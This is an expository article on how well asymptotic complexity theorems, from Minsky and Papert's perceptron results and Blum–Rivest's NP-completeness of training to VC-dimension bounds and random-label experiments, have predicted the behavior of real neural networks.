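# How well asymptotic complexity results have predicted the behavior of real neural networks

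## What an asymptotic result says, and how a finite network can test it

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires, and how that requirement grows with the size of the problem. Most of its theorems are asymptotic, meaning that they describe growth as the size goes to infinity, usually without stating the constants. Although a real neural network has a fixed size and runs on particular inputs, theorists have spent more than fifty years proving such theorems about which functions a network can compute, how hard it is to train, and how hard it is to check after training. Engineers later observed what some of these theorems predicted, but people who relied on others were misled.

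Researchers now also cite such theorems in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. How much a proof that a task is intractable tells us about a particular machine depends on details that short summaries of the theorem tend to leave out.

### Growth rates and hidden constants

Let n be the size of an input, such as the number of bits in a number or cities on a route. An algorithm runs in time O(g(n)) if there are constants C and n₀ such that it takes at most C·g(n) steps on every input of size n₀ or more. Ω(g(n)) means the same with "at least" in place of "at most". The definition sets no limit on how large C and n₀ can be. Theorists call a running time polynomial if it is at most some fixed power of n, such as n^3, and exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n. As a rule of thumb, they treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential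 time as infeasible.

The rule can fail badly at ordinary sizes. Suppose one method costs 2^(n/100) steps and another costs 10^6 · n^3.

| n | 2^(n/100) steps | 10^6 · n^3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10^12 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | 10^15 |
| 5,700 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^17 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10^18 |

The exponential method is faster until the input size n reaches about 5,700. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an input of size 1,000 takes the exponential method about a microsecond and the polynomial method more than eleven days. At size 10,000, the polynomial method takes about 32 years and the exponential method takes longer than the age of the universe. Someone whose inputs all have size 1,000 should therefore use the exponential method, even though it is considered intractable in asymptotic theory.

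Real results can be like this too. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that multiplies two n-digit numbers in less than O(n log n) time, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the new running time as n(log n)^0.999…, with a dozen or so nines. For numbers of a billion digits, if the constant factors are equal, the new algorithm reduces the running time by less than one part in a hundred billion. The result is a theoretical breakthrough, but it won't make multiplication faster in practice.

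### Worst cases, reductions and NP-hardness

An upper bound is a proof that a task needs at most a certain amount of a resource, usually obtained by giving an algorithm that needs no more than that. A lower bound is a proof that the task needs at least a certain amount, whatever algorithm is used. Lower bounds are much harder to prove because the proof has to cover algorithms that nobody has thought of yet.

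Either kind of bound must also specify which inputs it covers. A worst-case result concerns the hardest input of each size, which may be rare or never occur in practice. An average-case result concerns inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, which may not resemble real inputs.

The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a logical formula made up of clauses, each an OR of variables or negated variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables or negated variables. Checking a proposed assignment is fast, but the obvious way to find one that works is to try all 2^n assignments, where n is the number of variables.

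P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. Since then, theorists have usually proved a new problem NP-hard by reducing SAT, or another problem already known to be NP-hard, to it. They have used this method to prove that training a neural network is NP-hard.

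An NP-hardness proof shows that, if P and NP differ, a problem has hard instances, namely the odd-looking ones produced by translating a known hard problem into it. The proof gives no information about the other instances.

Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96%. The estimate had been 97%, then fell to 95% after a related conjecture collapsed that autumn.

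### Results that hang on a conjecture

Lower bounds are so hard to prove that much of complexity theory consists of conditional results, which are theorems that assume an unproved conjecture. Two famous conjectures had opposite outcomes in October 2026, and they illustrate how much such an assumption can be relied on.

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the constraints from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when only nearly all of them can be satisfied: for any small fractions ε and δ, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some assignment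 satisfies a 1 − ε share of the constraints from games where no assignment satisfies more than a δ share. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) paraphrases this, roughly, as the claim that satisfying many constraints together can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

Theorists proved many results that depended on the conjecture. One concerns Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and if the conjecture held, guaranteeing any more would be NP-hard. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the conjecture, together with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proof turned a large family of conditional hardness results into NP-hardness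 results. Aaronson also relays an observation from Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that OpenAI's paper proves hardness for Max Cut and related problems directly, without using the conjecture.

Later that October, by contrast, OpenAI and then Anthropic published proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm solves SAT with clauses of any fixed length in time whose exponent grows like n · log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every positive c. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, described in Cook's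 *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Dozens of lower bounds that rested on the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true, as Computational Complexity notes.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the new SAT algorithm does anything other than brute-force search. The version that attains the main bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The simpler version in the main text does so up to 2^(10^10) variables. On every formula that a computer could store, then, the new algorithm is brute-force search. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the refutation that SAT is easy in practice, or to drop an earlier inference from the hypothesis that it is hard.

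### The simplex method

Linear programming means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, such as profit subject to limits on labor and materials. With d variables and n constraints, the allowed solutions form a many-sided solid. If the solid has corners and an optimum exists, some corner is optimal. The simplex method, in use since 1948, moves from corner to neighboring corner until it cannot improve. A "pivot rule" picks the next corner.

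In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a family of hard problems for the simplex method. The task is to maximize x_d, where x_1 lies between 0 and 1 and each later x_j lies between ε·x_(j−1) and 1 − ε·x_(j−1). These constraints define a slightly squashed cube with 2^d corners, and under certain pivot rules the method visits exponentially many of them. Other theorists later found similar problems for almost every major pivot rule. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) calls these worst-case results "misleading" and notes that in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem.

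Theorists tried to explain the gap between the simplex method's worst-case and practical running times with average-case analysis. In the 1970s and 1980s they proved polynomial bounds for random linear programs, but random programs lack the structure of real ones. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng combined worst-case and average-case analysis in what they called smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the hardest problem it can, random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every number in it, and the analyst bounds the expected running time on the result. They proved that a version of the simplex method needs about σ^(−30) · d^55 · n^86 steps for a problem with d variables and n constraints. This bound is polynomial in d, n and 1/σ, which suggests that small random changes are enough to eliminate the worst cases.

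The bound is useless as a numerical estimate, though. For 10 variables and 100 constraints, the formula gives 10^227 steps even without the noise term, which only increases the number. The solid has at most about 1.7 × 10^13 corners, one for each choice of 10 constraints out of 100, so a method that never revisits a corner cannot take that long. A bound that rules nothing out is called vacuous, while a concrete bound gives informative numbers for a system of a given size. Bach and Huiberts have since reduced the formula to σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4), which gives about 80,000 times an unstated constant for the same example with σ = 0.01.

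Smoothed analysis is itself disputed as an explanation of the simplex method's speed. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) objects that it adds noise to every entry of a linear program, although in most real programs fewer than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero. If only the nonzero entries are perturbed, the simplex method still takes exponential time on the Klee–Minty cube under one well-known pivot rule. Smoothed analysis also gives better guarantees for noisier data, while software manuals advise users to supply their data as precisely as they can. The paper instead bases its assumptions on what simplex software does, including how it scales inputs and uses numerical tolerances, and derives a polynomial running time from them. This account seems more convincing, and it came more than fifty years after the theorem that the simplex method can take exponential time.

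*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that the conjecture was disproved in November 2026. It had held that a path of length polynomial in n and d always joins any two corners. On some solids, then, even a perfect pivot rule would need more than polynomially many steps from a badly chosen starting corner. This gives people who run simplex software no reason to change anything.

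### SAT solvers

Worst-case theory is also a poor guide to how SAT solvers perform in practice. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) notes that modern solvers routinely handle real formulas with millions of variables, although SAT is NP-complete. Engineers answer questions about chips and software by translating them into SAT, and parts of Intel's Core i7 processor were validated this way, according to *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012). The same survey reports that these solvers take exponential time on random formulas. Average-case theory correctly suggested that the simplex method would be fast in practice, but it is misleading for SAT solvers because industrial formulas are very different from random ones.

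Researchers only partly understand why industrial SAT formulas are easy to solve. One popular explanation is community structure, meaning that the formulas' variables fall into clusters with few links between them. Clustering alone cannot be the reason, because Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that solving formulas with good community structure is still NP-hard.

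Worst cases do occur. Solvers often fail on small formulas that people designed to be hard, even though they can handle far larger industrial ones. Worst-case theorems deserve more weight when someone is trying to find the bad input, as is common in security.

### What a network is, and what training finds

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, with many adjustable numbers called weights. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Layers of these units can approximate complicated functions.

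Networks are usually trained by some form of gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on example data. The computer repeatedly uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest, then takes a small step in that direction. There is no general guarantee that this process finds the best possible weights.

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates through a fixed number of layers. Each layer contains attention, which scores how relevant other tokens are to each token and updates that token with an average of their information, weighted by those scores. The model outputs probabilities for the next token, a program picks one and appends it to the text, and the process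 repeats.

Chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the model's input, so writing more tokens lets the model perform more sequential steps of computation than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass.

Theorems about neural networks can concern expressivity or learnability, which are easy to confuse. Expressivity is about which functions an architecture can compute with some choice of weights, while learnability is about which functions training finds from a realistic amount of data and computation. For example, someone who knows a cipher's secret key can set a network's weights by hand so that it decrypts messages. If the cipher is secure, however, no feasible amount of training on encrypted messages and their originals will find those weights, so the function is expressible but, for practical purposes, unlearnable.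 If no weights compute a function, training cannot learn it, but the existence of suitable weights does not guarantee that training will find them.

### Bringing a theorem to a finite machine

Strictly speaking, no experiment on a finite network can refute an asymptotic theorem. Any particular model accepts inputs only up to some length, so there are finitely many of them, and a big enough table of answers would handle them all. Such a table is possible only in principle, since for inputs of 300 bits it would need about 10^90 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But an experiment can refute a prediction that someone drew from the theorem.

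Researchers can test an asymptotic result on finite networks in two main ways. One is to take a task whose size n can vary, such as tracking a series of moves, and measure how accuracy or the computation required changes as n grows. The prediction was good if the theorem's growth rate appears at sizes that matter. The other is to work out the constants and calculate what the theorem implies for a network of a given size, much as cryptographers do in what they call concrete security. When theory and observation disagree, it is usually because the sizes of interest were below the crossover point, the real inputs differed from the theorem's, or the mathematical model omitted something that real networks have, and rarely because the proof is wrong.

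For any theorem about networks, we can ask what was proved, for which inputs and sizes, and on what unproved assumptions. We can then ask what people inferred from it about real systems, and what those systems did.

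## The hardness of training neural networks, 1969 to 2026

### Perceptrons

The first theorems people used to forecast the future of neural networks were about expressivity. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. It had a "retina" of on-off inputs, a layer of association units with fixed connections to parts of the retina, and an output unit that fired if the weighted sum of the association units' signals passed a threshold. Training changed only those weights, which is why people call the perceptron a single-layer machine.

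Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about such machines, in 1969. They asked what a perceptron can compute if each association unit sees only a small part of the retina. Olazaran (1991) explains two of their results in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. One concerns connectedness, or whether the black squares on the retina form a single object. Take a long, disconnected figure whose ends are too far apart for any unit to see both. Redrawing either end connects the figure, but redrawing both leaves it disconnected. To classify these figures correctly, the output unit's total must rise above the threshold when either end is redrawn. Since no unit sees both ends, the two increases add up when both are redrawn. The total is then even higher, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

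A perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of active inputs is odd, only if some association unit has a connection to every input. The smallest case is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 inputs and at most 40 connections per association unit, so it couldn't compute the parity of all its inputs with any choice of weights. This lower bound holds for any number of inputs and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, didn't dispute it but pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either.

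One extra unit between the inputs and the output is enough to compute XOR, as researchers knew well before 1969. They lacked a good way to train networks with several adjustable layers. About those networks Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile", yet many readers took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, conceded that it had shown much less than that. By then a network with a hidden layer had learned XOR, though it needed 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. (Learning parity on many inputs is a harder matter, which later theorems address.)

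The dates don't fit very well with the common claim, noted in an Open University article, that the book ended the perceptron's generous funding. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. The neural network group at Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding in 1966 and turned to robotics. But many of the book's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Papert admitted that it was written partly out of a belief that money was being wasted on networks.

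Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the official view that *Perceptrons* doomed neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules that was gaining institutional support and money. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, take a compatible view of AI's funding slumps in general, arguing that mathematical limits made the leading approaches fragile but didn't cause the slumps by themselves. *Perceptrons* most likely helped justify a decline in neural network research that had already begun.

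### The three-node theorem

Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient for every layer. Training was slow on the computers of the time, and theorists asked whether a much better algorithm could exist. In 1987 Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network has weights that produce the correct output on every training example. The problem remains NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. But Judd's networks had irregular connections and grew with the input, so small, regular networks might still have been easy to train.

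In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit a given list of labeled examples is NP-complete, even for a network with only two hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit receives all n binary inputs, and the output unit receives only the hidden units' signals. Each unit outputs +1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise.

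The proof is a reduction from set splitting, the problem of dividing a set into two parts so that no subset in a given collection lies entirely in one part. (The original proof uses set splitting, although Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar name 3-dimensional matching as the source problem.) In Blum and Rivest's small example, the set is {s₁, s₂, s₃} and the subsets are {s₁, s₂} and {s₂, s₃}. One solution puts s₁ and s₃ in the first part and s₂ in the second.

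In the training data, each element of the instance has its own input. The data consist of a positive example with every input off, a negative example for each element with only its input on, and a positive example for each subset with that subset's inputs on. The weights come from the solution. The first hidden unit has weight −1 for elements in the first part and weight 3, the number of elements, for the rest, so its weights are (−1, 3, −1). The second unit does the same for the second part, which gives (3, −1, 3). Both thresholds are −½.

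| Example | Origin | Label | First unit's sum | Second unit's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | all inputs off | + | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | s₁ | − | −1 | 3 |
| 010 | s₂ | − | 3 | −1 |
| 001 | s₃ | − | −1 | 3 |
| 110 | {s₁, s₂} | + | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | {s₂, s₃} | + | 2 | 2 |

Every positive example is above −½ in both units, and every negative example is below it in one of them. The output unit therefore only needs to compute AND.

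The proof must also show how to turn weights that fit the data into a valid split. If some weights fit the data with an AND at the output, an element goes in the first part when the first unit rejects its negative example, and in the second part otherwise. If {s₁, s₂} were entirely in the first part, the first unit's weights for s₁ and s₂ would both be below its threshold. That threshold is negative, because the unit accepts the example with all inputs off, whose sum is 0. The sum of two numbers below a negative threshold is even further below it, so the unit would also reject 110, which it must accept because 110 is a positive example. The same argument covers every other subset and the second unit, so the split is always valid.

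Three more inputs and six more examples rule out output functions other than AND, bringing this instance to 6 inputs and 12 examples. A fast method for deciding whether perfect weights exist would therefore quickly solve set splitting and every other problem in NP.

Blum and Rivest also noticed that a network with more weights can be easier to train on the same data. Training the three-node network is still NP-complete if the output unit computes XOR and each input can take three values. But the XOR of two threshold units depends on the sign of a product of two linear expressions, which expands to a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. A single threshold unit that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore fit any data that the three-node network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. For 100 inputs, the single unit has about 5,000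 weights, compared with about 200 in the three-node network.

### Why practitioners could train networks anyway

Engineers have since trained networks with many billions of weights. Unlike in the theorem's setting, they can choose the architecture, accept an imperfect fit, and train on real-world data rather than examples constructed to encode a set-splitting problem.

Accepting an imperfect fit doesn't by itself make the worst case tractable. Judd's proof covers fitting only two-thirds of the examples, and *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) cites a later proof that coming close to the lowest possible training error is also intractable in the worst case.

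Freedom to choose the architecture helps much more. Livni and colleagues point out that if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, one can set all the earlier weights at random and train only the output weights. The hidden units' outputs on the different examples will almost certainly be linearly independent, so some set of output weights fits every example. Finding those weights is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. For the 12 examples above, 12 random sigmoid units (smooth versions of threshold units) would be enough, whether or not the set-splitting instance has a solution.

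A network like that can fit any labels at all, and Livni and colleagues warned that it would overfit, although later networks with more weights than examples often predicted well. They also tested less extreme sizes. They passed random 150-dimensional inputs through a network with 60 hidden ReLUs and random weights, then trained new networks to reproduce its outputs by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples. The new networks had 60, 120, 240 or 480 hidden units, and training converged much faster with more units. Even the smallest new network could fit the data perfectly, since the data came from a network with 60 units, so the extra units helped by making good weights easier to find. The experiment used only synthetic data, so it didn't measure the contribution of natural data.

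Natural data must help make training feasible, because other hardness results apply whatever architecture the learner uses. Under cryptographic or average-case assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the outputs of every small two-layer threshold network on new examples, even if it can output any kind of predictor. In these theorems, an adversary can choose the target network and the distribution of inputs. The proof about oversized networks also doesn't cover today's language models, which have far fewer hidden units than the trillions of tokens they train on and never fit all those tokens exactly.

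Proofs that learning is tractable can be just as far from practice. Livni and colleagues proved that two-layer sigmoid networks are learnable in polynomial time if the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most a constant L. The bound contains the number of inputs raised to the power 4L · ln(11L² + 1). For L = 3, that exponent is about 55, so with the experiment's 150 inputs the term is about 10^120.

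### Real-valued weights and finite bits

Blum and Rivest's theorem is about threshold units. For ReLUs with real-valued weights, perfect training is probably harder still. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is complete for ∃R, the class of problems that reduce to the existential theory of the reals. That theory is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃R includes NP, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger.

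"Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete" proves that result for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs, even when the data have only 13 distinct labels. With one output, the problem is in NP. The proof does not rely on architectures designed to be hard to train, as an earlier ∃R result did. It also shows that whole-number data can force irrational weights. For example, a network can fit one such data set perfectly only if its weights involve √2, so a computer that stores weights as ordinary binary fractions cannot fit it exactly.

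Engineers don't need such a fit, and their computers store each weight in a small number of bits. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) therefore restricts the weights to rational numbers whose length in bits is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Under this restriction, training a ReLU network of any depth is NP-complete rather than ∃R-complete, because one can write down a proposed set of weights and check it quickly, whereas training deep networks whose units apply a polynomial, such as squaring, is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so 50 layers of squaring can turn a one-digit number into one with about 10^15 digits. A ReLU either passes on the weighted sum of its inputs or outputs zero, so numbers lengthen far more slowly in ReLU networks.

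Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that this contrast may help explain why engineers like ReLUs, but the explanation looks weak. Their main hardness proof uses an unusual loss function that picks a single bit out of a huge number, whereas real hardware rounds numbers as it computes. They show that with such rounding, computing outputs and gradients takes polynomial time for other activation functions too.

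Other theorists have looked for networks that an algorithm can train perfectly in polynomial time. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives such an algorithm for ReLU networks of any fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. It also shows how to enlarge any fixed-size architecture into one that has the same depth, is at least as expressive and can be trained in polynomial time. One way is to copy each shared neuron once for every neuron it feeds. As with Blum and Rivest's extra inputs, enlarging the network makes it easier to train.

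The running time is polynomial in the number of examples only for a network of fixed size, because the exponent grows with the network. Even with an exponent of 20, a data set of 1,000 examples would take 10^60 steps.

The problem becomes hard again when the network must be as small as possible. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that exactly minimizing the number of hidden neurons in such a network is NP-hard, even with one input and one output.

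### Whether the theorem misled anyone

Blum and Rivest presented their theorem as evidence that training is intrinsically difficult, and inferred that methods such as backpropagation were likely to run slowly. This prediction was wrong for the networks that engineers later built. But Blum and Rivest also advised readers to look for a suitable network and input encoding for each problem, which is roughly what engineers did.

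There is little sign that the theorem discouraged researchers. In 2014 Livni and colleagues called the hardness of training well known and, in the next sentence, described efficient training as normal practice. *Perceptrons* probably discouraged more people, but the part that discouraged work on deeper networks was a guess, not a theorem.

Most of the error, then, lay in how people interpreted the results, and they still make the same mistake. Bertschinger and colleagues, for example, call ∃R-completeness a strong indicator that training is difficult in practice as well as in theory, although they note that gradient descent trains networks with millions of neurons. Their own paper gives a reason to be cautious about that inference, since a network with more hidden neurons than data points can always fit the data exactly, provided that no two points have the same input but different outputs.

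## Generalization bounds and the theory of very wide networks, 1989 to 2026

A network with more weights than it needs is easier to train, but classical learning theory gave no reason to expect it to do well on new examples. For decades theorists tried to prove generalization bounds, which are limits on how much worse a trained network performs on new data than on its training data. Another group studied how networks behave as their layers become infinitely wide. The bounds hold for a finite number of examples and the infinite-width results are asymptotic, but engineers could compare both with real networks.

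### VC dimension and the standard bound

A network generalizes if it performs about as well on new examples as on its training examples. The generalization gap is its error rate on new examples minus its error rate on the training examples. A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on this gap.

The classical bounds depend on the VC dimension, a measure of capacity named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of functions "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can separate every labeling of three points that form a triangle, but they cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

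Suppose the class has VC dimension d, and the m training examples are drawn independently from some distribution. The standard bound, leaving out logarithms and a constant, is that with high probability every function in the class has a gap of at most √(d/m). A network's architecture defines such a class, with one function for each setting of the weights. In 1989 Eric Baum and David Haussler used this approach to show that a network of threshold units with W weights needs about W/ε training examples, leaving out a logarithm, for an error rate of ε on new examples. A network would need about ten training examples per weight to be sure of 90% accuracy.

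Modern ReLU networks have even larger capacity. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is between c · WL · log(W/L) and C · WL · log W, for some constants c and C.

For an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images, √(d/m) would be about 5.7 even if the VC dimension were only as large as the number of weights. That allows a gap of 570 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous because no gap can exceed 100 points. With ten layers and a constant of 1, the formula WL · log W gives a VC dimension of about 340 million and a permitted gap of more than 8,000 points. Guaranteeing a gap of ten points would then take 34 billion images. A better proof can't tighten this bound much, because Bartlett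 and colleagues' lower bound shows that some networks have a VC dimension of that order.

A vacuous bound doesn't predict that a network will fail. Learning theorists had also proved that for some distributions of data, no learner can succeed with far fewer examples than the VC dimension, but that is a worst-case result. Learning to classify photographs of cats and trucks may take far fewer.

### The random-label experiment

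Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested a remaining possible explanation for why networks generalize, which was that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. An image of a frog was then as likely to be labeled "ship" as anything else, so there was no relationship between image and label to learn. They trained standard networks on these randomly labeled images without changing the training settings.

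| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Inception and AlexNet are image-recognition designs. Inception, the classifier in the calculation above, memorized all 50,000 random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks also memorized labels for images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels but classified only 0.11% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

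The small Inception network had a generalization gap of about 14 points when trained on true labels and 90 when trained on random ones, with the same architecture, training method and images. Any explanation based only on those three things must allow a gap of 90 points in both cases, so it can't explain why the gap was about 14 points with true labels.

That excludes VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random labels on the given inputs. For these networks, Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1, so the resulting bound is trivial. Uniform stability, a limit on how much the trained network's loss can change when one training example is replaced, also fails. It is a property of the training algorithm that takes no account of the labels, so it can't distinguish training on real labels from training on random ones.

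Zhang and colleagues also tested regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. The networks in the table used none. Adding weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and randomly cropped copies of the images raised small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network already generalized well without them. On ImageNet, regularization raised accuracy more, from 59.8% to 77.84%, yet a network with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) still fitted 91% of random labels.

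Zhang and colleagues supported the experiment with an expressivity theorem, which shows that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as small Inception has. They were surprised that ordinary gradient descent easily found weights that memorized the labels.

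*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the effective class of functions were simple, training error on random labels would have been high, and it wasn't. The experiment doesn't rule out explanations that depend on the labels. For example, gradient descent might find a simple function when the data have a pattern and a complicated one when they don't.

### Bounds that grow with more data

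Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights, for instance on how far they have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether such bounds at least shrink as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every single example. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of examples, while two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, then, the networks made about 2.7 times fewer errors and the bounds became almost five times worse. (The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.)

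Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the proof technique behind nearly all these bounds. Proofs of this kind put an upper limit on the largest gap between test error and training error over a whole set of functions. They constructed cases where this technique must fail even if the set contains only functions that training produces, all with tiny test error.

Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label and many that contain only noise. After one pass of gradient descent, the weights on the informative coordinates point the right way, and the weights on the noisy coordinates are a sum of the noise in the training examples. The noise in a new input is unrelated to that sum and has little effect, so the classifier is nearly always right. But if the sign of all the noise in the training set is flipped, the classifier gets every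 example wrong, because the noise is now the opposite of what its weights fit. This altered set was exactly as likely to have been the training set as the original. A uniform bound must also hold for this classifier on the altered set, so its limit on the gap between training and test error can't be below about 100%.

The same thing happened in an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. But when Nagarajan and Kolter made a new data set by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label, the network misclassified every point in it.

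These are artificial tasks, and the theorem doesn't cover networks trained with explicit regularization. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that small improvements to the old bounds would have been enough.

### Ranking networks by their bounds

A numerically useless bound could still be informative if it were larger for networks that generalize worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 generalization measures for this property on 2,187 networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and batch size, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination. Repeats and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

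They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair incorrectly, and about 0 if it does no better than chance. The VC dimension bound scored −0.25, since the larger networks in the collection tended to generalize better. A bound based on the largest stretching factor of each layer's weight matrix scored −0.54, so it got roughly three pairs in four wrong. The best measures were based on sharpness, which is how quickly the training error rises when the weights are perturbed, and one of them scored 0.48. For comparison, the true generalization gap with a little random noise added scored 0.71.

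Averages like these can hide a measure's failures in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reexamined 24 of the measures and found that each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) still described many generalization measures as fragile.

### Bounds that are not vacuous

Meanwhile, a different approach had produced numerically informative bounds. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used PAC-Bayes theory, in which the bound grows with the information that training put into the network's weights instead of with the full range of functions the network could have computed.

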